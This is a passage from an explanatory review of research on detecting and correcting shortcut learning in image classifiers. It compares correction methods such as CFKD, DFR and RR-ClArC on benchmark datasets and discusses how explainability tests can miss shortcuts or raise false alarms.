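The result shows that explanations can contain more information than people notice, but it does not solve the engineer's problem. She has one network, not 140 labelled examples of networks with and without the same fault. The classifier also only had to separate two groups of networks, so it could have used any side effect of their training. A harder test would be to train it on networks that rely on squares or stripes, then try it on networks that rely on noise. If it still worked, developers might be able to build a detector for shortcuts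 nobody had thought of.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts with few examples

Delzer and Bender studied how well developers can correct a network when nearly all the training data contain the shortcut. They used five image collections:

- **Squares:** The task is to tell whether a small square is bright or dark, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** The task is to recognise smiling faces, and the shortcut is how solid a watermark looks.
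- **CelebA Blond:** The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17:** The task is to detect cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut is a colour difference between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** The task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle is growing, and the shortcut is its size.

The follicle data contained a natural shortcut. For the other collections, the researchers chose 1,000 images in which the shortcut was strongly related to the class. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, and each of the two groups of exceptions had only eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one group was this small.

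An ordinary network trained on the symmetric tissue images classified 99% of the validation images correctly. On test data with equal numbers of images from every group, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in its worst group.

The researchers compared five ways of correcting such networks.

| Method | Correction | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrain the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels for those images |
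| Group DRO | Retrain the whole network, giving more weight to groups with high loss | Group labels for all training and validation images |
| P-ClArC | Remove the shortcut's direction from the activations | Examples labelled as having or lacking the shortcut |
| RR-ClArC | Retrain with a penalty for responding to that direction | Examples labelled as having or lacking the shortcut |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Add edited images that mislead the network to the training data | An image generator and a teacher who can label the edited images |

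CFKD is the only one of these methods that works without anyone identifying the shortcut in advance. A generator edits each image until the network changes its answer. The teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If a face is still not smiling but its watermark has become more solid, the edited image goes into the training data with the label "not smiling". The network then has more examples in which the watermark is misleading.

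The next table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, when the researchers gave correct group labels to the methods that needed them.

| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
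| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD gave the best result on six of the nine datasets, counting the symmetric and asymmetric versions separately. Its advantage may come partly from how the comparison was designed. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so it supplied information the other methods lacked. DFR had to reuse the original training images, although its designers recommend setting some aside. Bender also helped develop CFKD. A fairer comparison would use human experts as teachers and give the other methods an equal amount of expert labelling.

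CFKD did not improve the network trained on the asymmetric tissue images. The images CFKD edited looked plausible to the researchers, who could not tell what was wrong. A pathologist might have seen the problem, but a developer without medical training would have the same difficulty.

Developers without group labels can try to obtain them with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps. This worked almost perfectly for the squares. In the symmetric smiling data, however, only 20% of the non-smiling faces that SpRAy labelled as having a solid watermark had one. With these labels, the average group accuracy of RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicle data it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which was worse than no correction. SpRAy produced no usable labels for the blond-hair data.

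SpRAy also grouped some tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue, and some faces by the colour of the background. In an experiment with a planted shortcut, this counts as a failure because SpRAy did not find the intended feature. But the network may have been using the bar or the background colour as well, and the researchers had no labels to check this.

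Even the successful groupings required many adjustments, and people had to draw most of the clusters by hand. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know about the shortcut could have reproduced these groupings. Their experiments therefore do not show that SpRAy would help a reviewer find an unknown shortcut.

### Core features that a network has learned but does not use

DFR assumes that a network trained on biased data still learns the core features, but that its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. If so, developers can correct the network by changing only the last layer.

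Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, provide evidence for the first part of this assumption. They trained a ResNet18 on a version of Waterbirds in which every land bird appeared over land and every water bird over water. The network was right on 99% of land birds over land and 94% of water birds over water. If it had used only the background, it would have been right on about 1% of water birds over land and 6% of land birds over water. The actual figures were 22% and 34%, so it must have used some features of the birds. It may have learned these features during its earlier training on ImageNet.

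They also tested a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. To test the network, the researchers inserted patches into malignant images. They retrained only the last layer on equal numbers from each group. In another version, they disconnected neurons whose heat maps fell mainly on the patch before retraining that layer.

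| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Patch neurons disconnected | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Both changes | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Retraining the last layer raised accuracy in the worst group from 37% to 51%, but this does not show that the network relied less on the patch. Inserting a patch into malignant images lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points before retraining and by 24 points afterwards. The retrained network also labelled more benign lesions malignant, so a general shift towards that label may explain much of the improvement.

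Disconnecting the patch neurons had little effect, which suggests that other neurons also carry information about the patch. Le and colleagues found that some neurons responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. Disconnecting such a neuron could damage a core feature as well as the shortcut.

If retraining the last layer makes a network much more accurate without the help of the shortcut, the earlier layers must contain useful information that the old last layer was not using well. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. DFR barely improved the network for symmetric Squares, but that network had already memorised all 32 images available for retraining. Its error on them was close to zero, so retraining had almost nothing to correct, even if the earlier layers did contain the core feature.

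### When "no fault found" is evidence of soundness

The tests can fail in both directions.

| Test | How it can miss a shortcut | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The image lacks the shortcut, or the shortcut is hard to see on a heat map | The map highlights a feature that the network ignores |
| Concept activation | Nobody thinks of testing the right concept | The concept's direction also contains part of a core feature |
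| Influential training images | The test image lacks the shortcut | Influential images share a tag for an unrelated reason |
| Clustering of heat maps | Too few images lack the shortcut, or the shortcut is complex | The clusters reflect harmless differences |
| Counterfactual images | The generator cannot produce the relevant change | The edit works like adversarial noise and does not show what the network normally uses |
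| Intervention | Another shortcut replaces the one removed | The edit damages a core feature or looks unnatural |

A clean review is stronger evidence that a network is sound when reviewers detect more of the shortcuts that exist. Suppose half of all networks rely on a serious shortcut and 90% of the others pass the review. If reviewers detect only 20% of the shortcuts, a network that passes still has a 47% chance of relying on one. If they detect 90%, the chance falls to 10%.

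An organisation could estimate how often its reviewers detect shortcuts by giving them some networks with planted shortcuts and some without, and not telling them which are which. Some of the planted features should be hard for people to see, because reviewers who find every hospital tag might still miss blurred backgrounds. The estimate would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones.

Before calling a network sound, a tester also needs positive evidence that it uses the core features. The tester can change the core feature and keep everything else the same, then keep the core feature and change everything else. The network's answer should change in the first case and stay the same in the second. To test a dog-and-cat classifier, for example, the tester could replace the dog with a cat in some photographs, and in others keep the dog but change the background, the surrounding objects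 and the lighting. Changing these together prevents the network from using one shortcut when another is removed.

If the classifier's answer stays the same in 300 randomly chosen changes of surroundings, the tester can be 95% confident that such changes affect fewer than 1% of answers. If its answer also changes when the animal is changed, the tester would be justified in calling it sound with respect to the kind of surroundings tested. For chest X-rays, testers would need to alter the signs of disease and nothing else, and radiologists would have to confirm that the edits met this requirement.
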